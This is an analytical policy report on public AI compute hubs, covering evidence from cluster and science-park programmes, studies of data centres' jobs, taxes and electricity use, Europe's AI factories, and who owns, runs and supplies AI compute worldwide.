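The cluster policy raised research spending and employment, but had little or no effect on sales, value added or exports. Joining a cluster did more for firms than taking part in a subsidised project, even though networking and shared services took less than 10 percent of the policy's budget. The main fund spent about €1.4 billion on 1,187 projects between 2006 and 2012. However, small firms that join a cluster are probably more ambitious than those that don't, and matching cannot fully correct for this.

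France Stratégie's *France's Business Clusters Found to Pay Off* (2017), a summary from the French government's policy institute, reports that firms' total research spending had risen by 2007, but the part they financed themselves did not rise until 2009. Public money therefore accounted for most of the increase in the first few years. Mar and Massard's review of earlier work found no evidence that French cluster policies produced more innovation than the higher research spending would explain.

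Japan's results look somewhat better. Mar and Massard report that Nishimura and Okamuro (2011) found positive effects on patenting and innovation among firms in Japan's cluster policies. Fontagné and colleagues list the same research among studies that found modest, short-lived gains at most. Both descriptions can be true, since a policy can increase patenting for a few years without changing an industry. In Belgium, according to Mar and Massard, Dujardin and co-authors found that a cluster policy raised employment but not productivity or exports.

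### Newcomers and firms already ahead

Supporters of public compute often say it will open AI to firms that could not otherwise afford to enter. Studies of science parks and clusters provide less evidence on this than their number suggests, partly because of their design.

| Programme | Who got in | Who gained | Firms the study could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's three parks | Firms with high research spending | Large and small listed firms | Unlisted firms, including most startups |
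| Shenzhen's parks | High-tech firms that met entry requirements | Tenants on average | Firms with low sales, and gains from new firms |
| Bavaria's programme | Firms in five chosen technologies | Mostly large firms | Firms founded after 1996 |
| French local productive systems | Firms in declining industries and regions | No clear group | Firms with 20 or fewer employees |
| French competitiveness clusters | Strong exporters in strong places | Small and medium-sized members, mainly in research and jobs | Firms the policy helped to create |

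The entries in the last column have a common cause. To measure how much a policy changed a firm, researchers need to observe the firm before the policy began. A company that exists only because of the policy has no such record, so it drops out of the analysis. These methods are therefore good at showing whether a policy strengthened existing firms, but they can show almost nothing about whether it created new ones. All of them would leave out TSMC, the most valuable company to come out of any science park.

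Among the firms the studies cover, public support usually went to those already doing well. The French clusters and Taiwan's entry rules both favoured strong firms, and in Bavaria large firms also gained more. The one programme that reached weak firms gave them almost no money and had almost no effect. Hasan et al. (2020), cited by Fukugawa and Chang, found a similar pattern among small firms in Taiwan, where cities with science parks had the most productive ones. The paper attributes this to parks attracting productive firms and competition pushing out weaker ones.

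Some studies do find benefits. Albahari and colleagues' review cites Cumming and co-authors (2019), who found that parks raised startups' survival rate, and other studies in which parks mattered for companies founded by academics. Studies disagree about whether younger or older tenants benefit more. Fukugawa and Chang remark that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how parks affect new companies, given that parks exist partly to produce them.

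The effect of subsidised compute on market concentration depends on which firms are compared. A national AI company that gets most of a subsidised cluster becomes stronger against domestic startups, and may also become a more serious rival to the American companies that lead the market. Bavaria's large manufacturers were similarly much bigger than their local suppliers but ordinary competitors abroad. A government could therefore make the world market slightly less concentrated while making its own market more so. It should know which of these effects it is paying for, and that depends partly on how it allocates chips. Long application forms and large minimum orders are likely to favour established firms, as they may have done in France, while small allocations with quick decisions would leave more room for newcomers.

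### What the better programmes had in common

The best-supported common feature of the programmes with the clearest gains is that most recipients already did their own research. This feature appears in Taiwan's entry rules and in the Spanish evidence that firms without research gained nothing, and it fits the theory of absorptive capacity. But no government randomly assigned firms to do research, so another trait common among firms that do it, such as good management, could explain part of the difference.

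The better programmes gave firms people to work with as well as money. Bavarian companies got easier access to public institutes, and small French firms gained more when they had both a cluster's services and a project grant. The French study is the only one of these evaluations that compares two instruments within the same policy, which makes it more informative than a comparison between countries. Its results suggest that a hub would benefit from spending a little of its budget on engineers who help new users, since a few salaries cost far less than a rack of accelerators. But the study measures cluster membership as a whole, so it does not show which services mattered.

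Successful programmes usually built on existing strengths, such as Bavaria's manufacturers, the strong French exporters or the engineers ITRI had trained. The evidence that this caused their success is weak because of the selection problem that also affects zone studies. Comparing France's two policies doesn't settle the matter, because the one that chose weak firms also spent far less per firm.

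Hsinchu suggests a more specific lesson, which is to first build a public laboratory whose own staff master the foreign technology, and then build the campus around it. Its outcome is by far the most impressive, but the research design is the weakest, since Hsinchu is a single case that people study because it succeeded. Albahari and colleagues note that most published histories of individual parks describe successes. Other countries also founded public laboratories and licensed foreign technology in the 1970s, and a fair test of the Taiwanese approach would have to include those that did not produce a company like TSMC.

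## Direct studies of data centres and public supercomputers

Economists have studied data centres mainly in the United States, where states compete for them with tax breaks. Their papers cover jobs, taxes, house prices and electricity. There is less research on public supercomputers, and most of it is about what users produce with them.

### Jobs and taxes in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Since 2010 the state has exempted large ones from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators, normally if a site creates 50 jobs and brings $150 million of investment. The big operators are American, so Virginia is not a test of what happens when a foreign partner leaves, but its records on jobs and taxes are unusually good.

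The main evaluation is *Data Centers in Virginia*, published in December 2024 by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. A typical 250,000-square-foot data centre costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, and about 50 people work there full time, roughly half of them contractors such as electricians and guards. A distribution centre of the same size can employ almost 400.

Virginia's data centres had just over 8,000 full-time workers in fiscal year 2023. VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the state's association of counties, puts their power needs at 5 gigawatts, which works out at about 1.6 jobs per megawatt. In the newest official figures, from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), operators reported adding 2,807 jobs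 and investing $80.6 billion in fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

The ratios are similar in a small African case. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a $300 million American government investment in Africa Data Centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs.

| | Permanent jobs per megawatt | Investment per permanent job |
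|---|---|---|
| Virginia, all data centres, 2023 | 1.6 | – |
| Virginia, typical building | – | $5 million to $6.5 million |
| Virginia, jobs added in 2024 and 2025 | – | $28.7 million |
| Africa Data Centres | 3.2 | $3 million |

The $28.7 million figure overstates the cost per job because some of the investment replaced old servers and so preserved existing jobs. AI chips also cost far more than ordinary servers, which is why the hypothetical hub in the theory section needed about $27 million per job.

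JLARC's headline estimate is much larger, at 74,000 jobs a year. Its consultants used an input-output model, which applies fixed ratios to the industry's spending to estimate jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where data centre and supplier workers spend their wages. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the results of such models as gross impacts. If an electrician wires a data centre instead of a hospital, the model counts the job at the data centre but doesn't subtract the one at the hospital.

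About 59,000 of the 74,000 jobs depend on construction. A building takes 12 to 18 months to put up, so Virginia has to keep building at the same pace to maintain those construction jobs.

These models can produce very optimistic forecasts. *Data Centers* (2026), an article on Brazil, reports an estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would sustain 1,860 permanent jobs. The estimate came from the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, and a data-centre developer helped to pay for it. At Virginia's ratio of 1.6 on-site jobs per megawatt, the data centre would employ 160 people. Virginia's model estimates 15,000 operating jobs, or about three per megawatt, when it includes jobs supported by suppliers and workers' spending. At that ratio, the Brazilian site would sustain only about 300 jobs.

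The estimated tax cost of each job depends on the same choice of what to count. JLARC credits the tax exemption with 84 jobs for every $1 million of tax forgone, or about $12,000 per job. Dividing the $3.2 billion of tax that operators saved in 2024 and 2025 by the 2,807 permanent jobs they added gives $1.15 million per job. The second figure is too high, for the same reason as before, but a host country that wants permanent technical staff should look at figures of that kind.

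JLARC also found some evidence of learning, though mostly in the building trades. An electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia expanded its apprenticeship courses from 300 to 500 people, and workers could move from one data-centre site to the next without leaving the state. Some makers of cooling and electrical equipment opened or expanded in Virginia to serve the market. But 68 percent of the industry's investment went to computing and mechanical equipment, mostly from other states or abroad, and Virginia has not attracted a major server manufacturer despite having the largest data-centre market in the world.

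Whether the exemption pays for itself depends partly on whose revenue counts. JLARC found that the state recovered 48 cents for each dollar it gave up, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive. The Department of Taxation included local governments and expected $5.35 billion in revenue over five years, against $3.23 billion of exempted tax. Two-thirds of that revenue goes to counties and cities, which tax buildings and equipment. Loudoun County gets 31 percent of its local tax revenue from data centres. Because rates vary, the same $150 million of equipment would bring one county $10.8 million in tax over five years and another $0.4 million. A government that waives these taxes to win a campus could be giving up the largest benefit the campus would bring.

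The other uncertainty is additionality. If a share *s* of the investment would have come without the exemption, those companies would have paid the sales tax too, and Virginia's governments would have collected

*s* × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion) = *s* × $8.58 billion.

They actually expect $5.35 billion, so the exemption raises revenue as long as *s* is below 5.35 / 8.58, or about 62 percent. The department assumes that *s* is 10 percent, following an earlier JLARC review. Companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, and the two large American markets without one, in California and northern New Jersey, are small for their locations. But companies that benefit from a tax break have an incentive to call it decisive, and expensive land may also explain why the California and New Jersey markets are small.

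### Comparing counties

Counties with data centres were already growing faster than others before the centres were built. To account for this, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright's *New evidence on data center employment effects*, published by Brookings, compares places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. The study covers about 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects, with employment data from 2003 to 2024.

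Bahar and Wright find that employment in data processing rose by 56 percent in the decade after a place's first large data centre opened. The sector is small, so in a typical county this means 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, while house prices rose by 2 to 5 percent, so local property owners gained even where workers did not. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* summarises an earlier version of the study, which used a different comparison group. Bahar and Wright have since revised the results for jobs, wages and house prices, and the figures may change again. Companies may also cancel projects because a local economy is weakening, which would make the surviving projects look better than they are.

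Their most useful result for hubs is that telecommunications employment also rose where Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta built a data centre for its own work, but not where a landlord leased space to remote tenants. The rise was probably because the companies' own sites needed fibre connections and network staff. A campus that rents capacity to foreign tenants is closer to the leased facilities. Tax breaks were worth 62 percent of construction investment in the counties with leased facilities and only about 2 percent in the others, so the type that created fewer jobs received larger subsidies relative to investment.

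Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, use a different method to study American counties between 1995 and 2020. They use an instrument, a variable that affects how many data centres a county gets but should have no other link to its economy. It combines two features that counties already had, closeness to long-distance fibre lines and a large college-educated urban population in 1980, with the later growth of data-centre revenue abroad. The idea is that rising world demand pushed data centres towards counties that suited them, whatever else was happening there.

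A county whose cumulative data-centre revenue grew 2.7 times more than another's had about 29 percent more growth in data-processing jobs and 3.9 percent more in total employment. Data processing accounts for less than 1 percent of county employment, so nearly all of the 3.9 percent has to come from other industries. This could be a spillover from data centres, but a simpler explanation is that cities with many graduates in 1980 grew for many other reasons over the next forty years, which would make the instrument invalid.

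A check within the study supports this. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on construction almost disappeared. The gain in data-processing jobs was still about 25 percent.

Both studies support a modest rise in data-processing employment where the facilities are built. Neither measures whether those jobs moved from elsewhere in the country, and the job category includes both people who swap failed drives and people who design clusters. Most of the data also predate the largest AI campuses, which have far more computing power per building and probably fewer staff per megawatt.

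### Electricity, and the case of Ireland

Economists disagree about how data centres affect electricity prices. Alvarez and colleagues found that data centres raised them slightly, but this effect also vanished when they compared counties within the same state. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5 percent for a given level of household demand. A large customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed cost of power lines, as long as the grid has spare capacity. When it doesn't, the utility has to build more, and prices can rise. Bahar and Wright note that power supply costs in the grid region that includes Virginia rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, with data centres responsible for almost two-thirds of the increase.

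Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that data centres used 23 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015. Their consumption grew by 10 percent in 2025, to 7,663 gigawatt-hours, while all other customers' consumption grew by 2 percent. Total consumption rose by 34 percent over the decade, which implies that data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the increase.

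Irish data centres drew an average of about 875 megawatts in 2025. At Virginia's ratio of jobs to capacity, they would employ something like 1,400 people, though the real number could be somewhat higher because average draw is lower than capacity. We can't tell from electricity figures how many companies Ireland lost because they could not get a grid connection, and that would be the most important displacement to measure.

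### Public supercomputers and research output

Public supercomputers are easier to study than commercial data centres in one respect: researchers can count what their users publish. Finding those users is awkward, though, because scientists have no standard way of citing a machine. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) identifies them by searching papers' acknowledgments for words such as "supercomputer". The search deliberately excludes cloud computing. It also misses companies, which rarely publish, so it suits a university cluster much better than a hub meant for startups.

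*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) compares computing capacity with the salaries of the staff who help researchers use it at five American research universities. It estimates the yearly output associated with a small increase in each.

| | 100 more teraflops of capacity | $100,000 more in support salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 25 | 135 |
| High-impact publications | 4 | 21 |
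| Research spending | $3.1 million | $14.5 million |
| Doctorates | 1.6 (not significant) | 7.7 |

Support staff explained 39 percent of the variation in publications and capacity 15 percent. The table links each additional engineer to 135 papers and $14.5 million of research, which is far too much to be the effect of one hire. Growing universities hire more support staff, win more grants and publish more at the same time, and five universities are too few to separate the effect of staff from that of growth. The result is consistent with the French cluster study's finding on networking and advice, but both findings are weak, and even together they don't justify expecting returns close to those in the table.

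Through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which began in January 2024, the US National Science Foundation helps researchers and teachers get time on computers provided by public agencies and companies. A list of projects that received time can show how widely such a scheme reaches, but not how many of them would have found computing elsewhere, as strong teams usually can.

### Europe's AI factories: supply and demand

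The European Union's "AI factories" are public supercomputers with support services for researchers, startups and small firms. They are smaller than the planned gigafactories and further along in development. Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe's artificial intelligence development network* (2025) reports 19 of them in 16 countries, with €2.6 billion committed. A January presentation by Axner (2026) listed ten whose promised new systems were still to come.

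Companies can apply in three ways. Beginners can get a small trial allocation, which EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises within two working days on a first-come, first-served basis. EXCELLERAT's *Open calls and funding* describes the other two, a fast lane for up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a large-scale route for larger requests. Fifty thousand GPU-hours is equivalent to running 100 chips for about three weeks, which is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but far too little to train a frontier model.

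Small firms have shown interest in using public supercomputers. When FFplus, a related European programme, invited them to propose generative AI projects, its second call reached its limit of 250 proposals in under 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre in the programme. FFplus also pays firms towards their costs, so some may have applied mainly for the money.

Those 250 proposals are few compared with the number of projects a hub could support. The hypothetical 100-megawatt hub reserved 18,000 chips for domestic users, which would provide 18,000 × 8,760 = 158 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough for more than 3,000 fast-lane projects at the maximum size. To use all of that time, a country would need thousands of teams able to handle such an allocation every year. Otherwise the machines would stand idle or the operator would rent them to foreign tenants. The number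 of capable applicants may therefore limit what a host country learns well before the number of chips does.

Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) looks more closely at who those applicants might be. The European think tank interviewed ten organisations in Poland, including five startups in healthcare, space and defence. The startups wanted free computing time, quick decisions, protection for their data and an easy way to switch to a commercial cloud. They valued local human support and access to data just as much as the computing. Interface found that access to a gigafactory was not a priority for them. However, Poland's two AI factories had not opened at the time of the interviews, so the startups were describing what they expected to need.

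Stuttgart's supercomputing centre has more experience. It has already served companies on older machines while waiting for its AI factory's new system, according to *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* (Faye, 2026). Each customer gets one regular contact person. The centre's director, Bastian Koller, wants customers to be able to move to a big commercial cloud and back. Being able to move protects them against dependence on the centre, but a successful customer may end up on an American cloud. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the customer's engineers could still move the work back.

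Allocation data would be conclusive only if each factory published the hours that applicants requested and received, by type of user and purpose. A factory that grants small firms 90 percent of what they ask for has spare capacity or too few applicants, while one that grants 10 percent has a case for more chips. The figures should separate training from inference, because users learn much more from training.

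### Similar money, different remains

Virginia's tax exemption for data centres cost the state $3.2 billion in two years, roughly what the EU has committed to all 19 AI factories. The exemption brought buildings worth many times that sum, thousands of construction jobs and a lot of local tax revenue. After five years, the owners decide whether to buy new servers, and most of what they know about running them stays inside their companies. The EU's machines will also be out of date in about five years, and they bring in little or no tax. Only what the users learned will remain, and they can take that to any employer or any other machine.

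Public supercomputers are therefore more likely than commercial data centres to build domestic expertise, but this conclusion rests more on theory than on measurement. Studies of commercial data centres count jobs, and studies of academic supercomputers count papers. A country could do well on both measures and still need foreign help to run a large cluster.

### A study that would measure expertise

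A government could directly measure whether a compute hub builds lasting national capability by following two groups of people for about ten years. One is everyone who applies for computing time, including those the hub turns down. The other is the hub's technical staff and the engineers whom the operator shortlisted but didn't hire. With their consent, researchers could link both groups to tax and employment records, as economists did with supplier firms in Costa Rica. They could then see each year who was still in the country, who had moved to a domestic employer or started a company, and who was doing work that needs the same skills.

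The comparison group matters most in a study of a public supercomputer's effects. If a panel scores applications, researchers can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be nearly as good. Better still, the panel could reject the weak applications, accept the outstanding ones and choose among the rest by lottery. Some unsuccessful applicants will rent computing from a cloud company, so researchers would learn what the public machine added to what people could already get.

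Such a study needs more people than one call for proposals provides. Suppose 20 percent of rejected applicants are doing advanced AI work in the country after five years, and access raises this to 30 percent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 290 people in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

Nineteen AI factories could reach that number together easily.

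Employment records still wouldn't show whether a hub could survive its foreign partner's departure. To test this, the operator could switch off its remote access for a week each year while local staff ran the cluster, and an outside engineer could record what failed and how long each repair took. Fewer failures each year would be good evidence that the local team was learning. The contract would have to allow the exercise, and the government would have to keep the rejected applications from the first round, so both need to be arranged before the hub opens.

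## Inventories of who owns, runs and supplies AI compute

Whether a country could keep its compute running without foreign help depends on what foreign companies own, run and supply there now. Several research groups have tried to measure this, and their figures vary widely with the method. In one set of data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies run 18 percent of the projects, which account for 48 percent of the total value. If researchers count every role, including selling the chips, American companies take part in 93 percent of AI projects by value.

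### Location, operator and chip maker

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels of control: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. They examined nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. They recorded which chips customers could rent in each cloud region, which is a cluster of connected data centres.

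ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a summary of the study, reports that 132 of the 225 regions offered AI accelerators. These were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* counts the regions that each country's companies run, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports who has domestic chip suppliers.

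| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| AI cloud regions its companies run worldwide | 87 | 39 | 6 (all European companies) |
| Domestic supplier of the accelerators | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU has about as many regions as the United States, but non-European companies run at least 21 of its 27, since European companies run only six in total. American companies run 87 regions, at most 26 of them in the United States, so they run at least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere.

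These counts show where a customer can rent AI chips, but not how many chips are there. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes similar data, grades each location by its best chip, so a location with eight Nvidia H100s gets the same grade as one with 80,000. Changes over time are also hard to interpret because the number of companies covered has changed. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot that found 187 regions across six cloud companies. The later count covered nine companies, so some of the increase may come from the added ones.

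The larger problem for judging hubs is that Hawkins and colleagues counted only public clouds. Their count excludes Isambard-AI, which is a university machine, and any cluster that a company builds for its own use. Their figures describe the market that governments are reacting to better than what governments have built.

### France at all three levels

Adastra2, a public AI machine in Montpellier, shows how one country can score differently at each level. According to project records in the CNAS index, it cost €25 million, and academic and industrial researchers can apply to use it. GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, owns it, and CINES, a public computing centre, runs it. AMD designed its 112 accelerators and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the system. Both companies are American.

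France therefore controls the location and the operator but not the chips. Hosting the compute took money, a building and a power connection. Running it took trained staff, whom France had because it has run public supercomputers for decades. Supplying the chips would take a company able to design a competitive accelerator and a factory able to make it, and very few countries have either. The French company SiPearl designs general-purpose processors for European supercomputers, but not accelerators.

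Two other projects in the index score differently:

| Project | Location | Operator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adastra2 | France | French public centre | AMD (American) |
| Helios | Poland | Polish university centre | Nvidia (American) |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | Oracle (American) | Nvidia (American) |

Abu Dhabi might therefore have problems within days if Oracle withdrew, while losing AMD would affect France mainly when Adastra2 needed replacing.

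The operator's nationality is often unclear. OVHcloud is French and sells its own cloud service, which the European Central Bank chose for its digital euro project. S3NS and Bleu are also French, but S3NS runs Google's software and Bleu runs Microsoft's. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Classified by owner, S3NS is French and Amazon's cloud is American, although people in Europe run both.

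A country can also have strong companies in the AI supply chain but few operations on its own soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four, including the packaging and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither domestic companies nor domestic operations alone give a government control.

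### Who operates data centres outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers more than the big cloud providers. Richardson and colleagues used the AI search tool Perplexity to search for "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, then checked the underlying news articles and announcements by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. The projects are public, private or joint, so only some are state-built hubs. The researchers recorded a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services.

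| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The projects run by American companies are the biggest, with an average recorded value of about $1.2 billion, roughly four times the average for the rest. Value is the better guide to computing power, although many projects have no published price.

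Because the operators of 36 percent of total value are unidentified, American companies' share could be anywhere from 48 percent, if they run none of it, to 84 percent, if they run all of it. Among projects with a known operator, their share is 48 / 64 = 75 percent. Richardson and colleagues think 48 percent may be too low for data centres that already exist. But large American companies usually publicise their projects, so local firms may be more common among the unidentified operators than among the known ones.

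Richardson and colleagues also say that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the projects by value. That figure combines the 48 percent run by American companies with the 5 percent run by Chinese companies, but most of the Chinese-run projects are in China, where those companies are domestic. Chinese-run projects outside China account for only 1 percent of the total value. Counting the Chinese-run projects in China as domestic makes the foreign share about 49 percent and the confirmed domestic share about 15 percent.

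The dataset can also give a rough estimate of how much of the world's compute American law might reach, either because it is in the United States or because an American company runs it. Richardson and colleagues start from a market-research estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and add the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The calculation assumes that the 775 projects represent all computing capacity outside the United States. China probably has much of that capacity, but the dataset covers it poorly because China publishes little about its computing projects, so 76 percent may be too high.

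Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE and most of the other campuses that now dominate the debate. The evidence on chips is probably the least out of date. In every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips, an American company had designed them, including projects with no other visible American partner.

### Government-backed projects

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index comes closest to an inventory of state-built hubs because it includes only projects with substantial public money that governments tie to national interests. The August 2026 update covers 184 projects through June. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that 67 countries are behind them and that 40 percent of those countries have only one project. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of all projects and 80 percent of those begun in the first half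 of 2026.

The total has grown partly because researchers have become better at finding projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a blog post by one of the index's creators, gives 139 projects for the first version, published in April. The August total was 45 higher, but governments started only 41 projects in the first half of the year, so at least four of the additions must be older.

Ten countries account for about 90 percent of disclosed spending, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine money already spent with signed contracts, approved budgets and announced plans, so they could change substantially. Even a firm budget is not a reliable measure of computing power. The Abu Dhabi cloud has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 accelerators, or almost $900,000 per accelerator, while Adastra2 cost about $236,000 per accelerator. The Abu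 Dhabi budget presumably covers many things besides chips, but all of it would count as AI investment in a ranking by spending.

Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious problems, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, for 12 percent of the announced projects they studied. The rate was 36 percent in Russia and 30 percent in Malaysia and Pakistan. The true rates are probably higher, because companies publicise their plans more than their failures.

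More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of all these projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in April to 37 percent in August, and it is about half among projects added since January.

This might mean that governments are relying more on domestic companies, but new projects have often not chosen their suppliers yet. The index lists only Spanish and EU partners for 1HealthAI, a planned AI factory in Galicia, and gives its accelerators as "not specified". Unless a European company produces a competitive accelerator very soon, the chips will almost certainly be foreign, which will move the project into the other group.

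A foreign partner may have no control. The University of Cape Town is setting up shared computing for African researchers with money from British and Canadian public bodies. The university leads the project and hosts the machines, so it could run them after the funders left, though it might struggle to replace them. Counting only foreign partners would make the Cape Town project look more dependent than the Spanish one.

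### Models trained from scratch

The index also shows governments trying to reduce dependence on foreign models. By June 2026 it included 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS says the projects lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

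A smaller model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents. Apertus translated them better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. This is good evidence of domestic expertise, because Swiss staff trained, adapted and deployed the model.

A country that trains a model from scratch may still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. The UAE trained its Falcon models from scratch on Amazon's cloud, using Nvidia chips, according to Lawfare. Its engineers learned to train a model, and anyone can keep a copy because the weights are open. But if Amazon had refused to provide computing for the next version, the UAE would have needed another supplier to train it.

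### What "sovereign" products hand over

Inventories usually list suppliers but not the terms of sale. Meinhardt and colleagues fill part of this gap by comparing the products American companies sell to governments as "sovereign." These products differ greatly in what the customer gets.

| Product | What the customer gets | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia "AI factory" | A complete system in the country, often run by a local telecoms company | The chip designs, much of the software and the supply of new chips |
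| Cloud run by the American company, with extra controls | Local data processing and, from Microsoft, encryption keys that the customer holds | Ownership and day-to-day operation |
| Cloud run by a local partner | Administrator access under a local company | The underlying software |
| Disconnected cloud | A standalone system that security-cleared local staff run | The underlying software, and possibly some remaining means of disruption |
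| OpenAI for Countries | Local access to adapted models, and sometimes a data centre | The model weights and the ability to retrain them |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend the cloud services they run themselves in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that this amounts to admitting that Washington could give such an order. A cloud run by a local partner offers more protection because the partner's own staff hold administrator access. A disconnected cloud should offer the most, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether some of these systems are as isolated as the sellers claim.

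Local engineers are also most likely to learn from the partner-run and disconnected clouds, because they have to keep the systems working. But an operator's nationality doesn't show how skilled its staff are. Nvidia sells its AI factories as ready-made systems that, in some cases, a customer can set up within 90 days. A telecoms company that bought one would count as a domestic operator from the first day, whether its engineers could rebuild the cluster or only follow the supplier's manual.

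By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI for Countries agreements, six of which concerned only education. They disclose that their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that one of them, James Landay, consults for Google. Their conclusions are not flattering to these companies, however. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay says changing the cloud company behind a country's AI is like changing cable providers, but much harder.

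### Concentration at each layer

Hubs could make one layer of the AI market less concentrated and another more concentrated. None of these inventories measures companies' market shares year by year, but together they give some idea of whether concentration is rising or falling at each layer.

Chips are the most concentrated. The market-research firm Counterpoint studied more than 170 national AI models in 55 countries outside the United States and China. It found that 92.4 percent used Nvidia chips for training or inference, 4.1 percent used AMD's and 1.7 percent used those of Cerebras, as Park (2026), in *Sovereign AI Around the World Depends on Nvidia*, reported for the South Korean news site iNews24. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Here the score is

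92.4² + 4.1² + 1.7² ≈ 8,560.

American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

CNAS gives a much lower figure, with Nvidia chips in 45 percent of government-backed infrastructure projects. That figure is a minimum because the total includes projects, like 1HealthAI, that have not named a chip supplier. The other 55 percent of projects have not necessarily found an alternative to Nvidia.

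Hubs probably reduce concentration in cloud computing a little, because a national supercomputer or a telecoms company's AI factory lets users rent computing from someone other than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Governments may still end up using one of those three companies, because the three buy so many chips that they can bargain with Nvidia better than a small country can.

Concentration has fallen most clearly in the models that governments adapt. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama, and about three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models were almost absent from the index before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Their spread and the growing number of models trained from scratch give governments more choice than they had two years ago. These changes have much less effect on the frontier, where American and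 Chinese companies still make nearly all the top-ranked models.

A hub can therefore shift a country's dependence from cloud companies to Nvidia. Suppose a ministry builds an AI factory with Nvidia chips instead of renting computing from Google, which offers its own chips as well as Nvidia's. The ministry then becomes Nvidia's customer rather than Google's. It may still prefer this, because losing a chip supplier would harm it more slowly than losing a cloud account.

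### Do public orders enlarge the leaders?

Singh and Sengupta argue that sovereign AI programmes guarantee demand for the whole industry because governments have promised to keep buying. They also call governments the largest customers for the core components of AI, but Nvidia's sales do not support that, since sovereign AI reportedly brings in only about 14 percent of its revenue. Their argument about guaranteed demand is stronger. The big American cloud companies are designing chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Nvidia is courting governments and telecoms companies partly to depend less on those cloud companies. Government orders could then help Nvidia keep its lead as its biggest customers become rivals.

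This invented example shows how much government purchases might matter. Private buyers spend $100 billion on accelerators, 75 percent of it with the leading company. Governments then spend $15 billion, of which $13.8 billion (92 percent) goes to the same company. Its market share rises from 75 percent to (75 + 13.8) / 115 = 77 percent. If governments had spent half their money with rivals, its share would have fallen to (75 + 7.5) / 115 = 72 percent.

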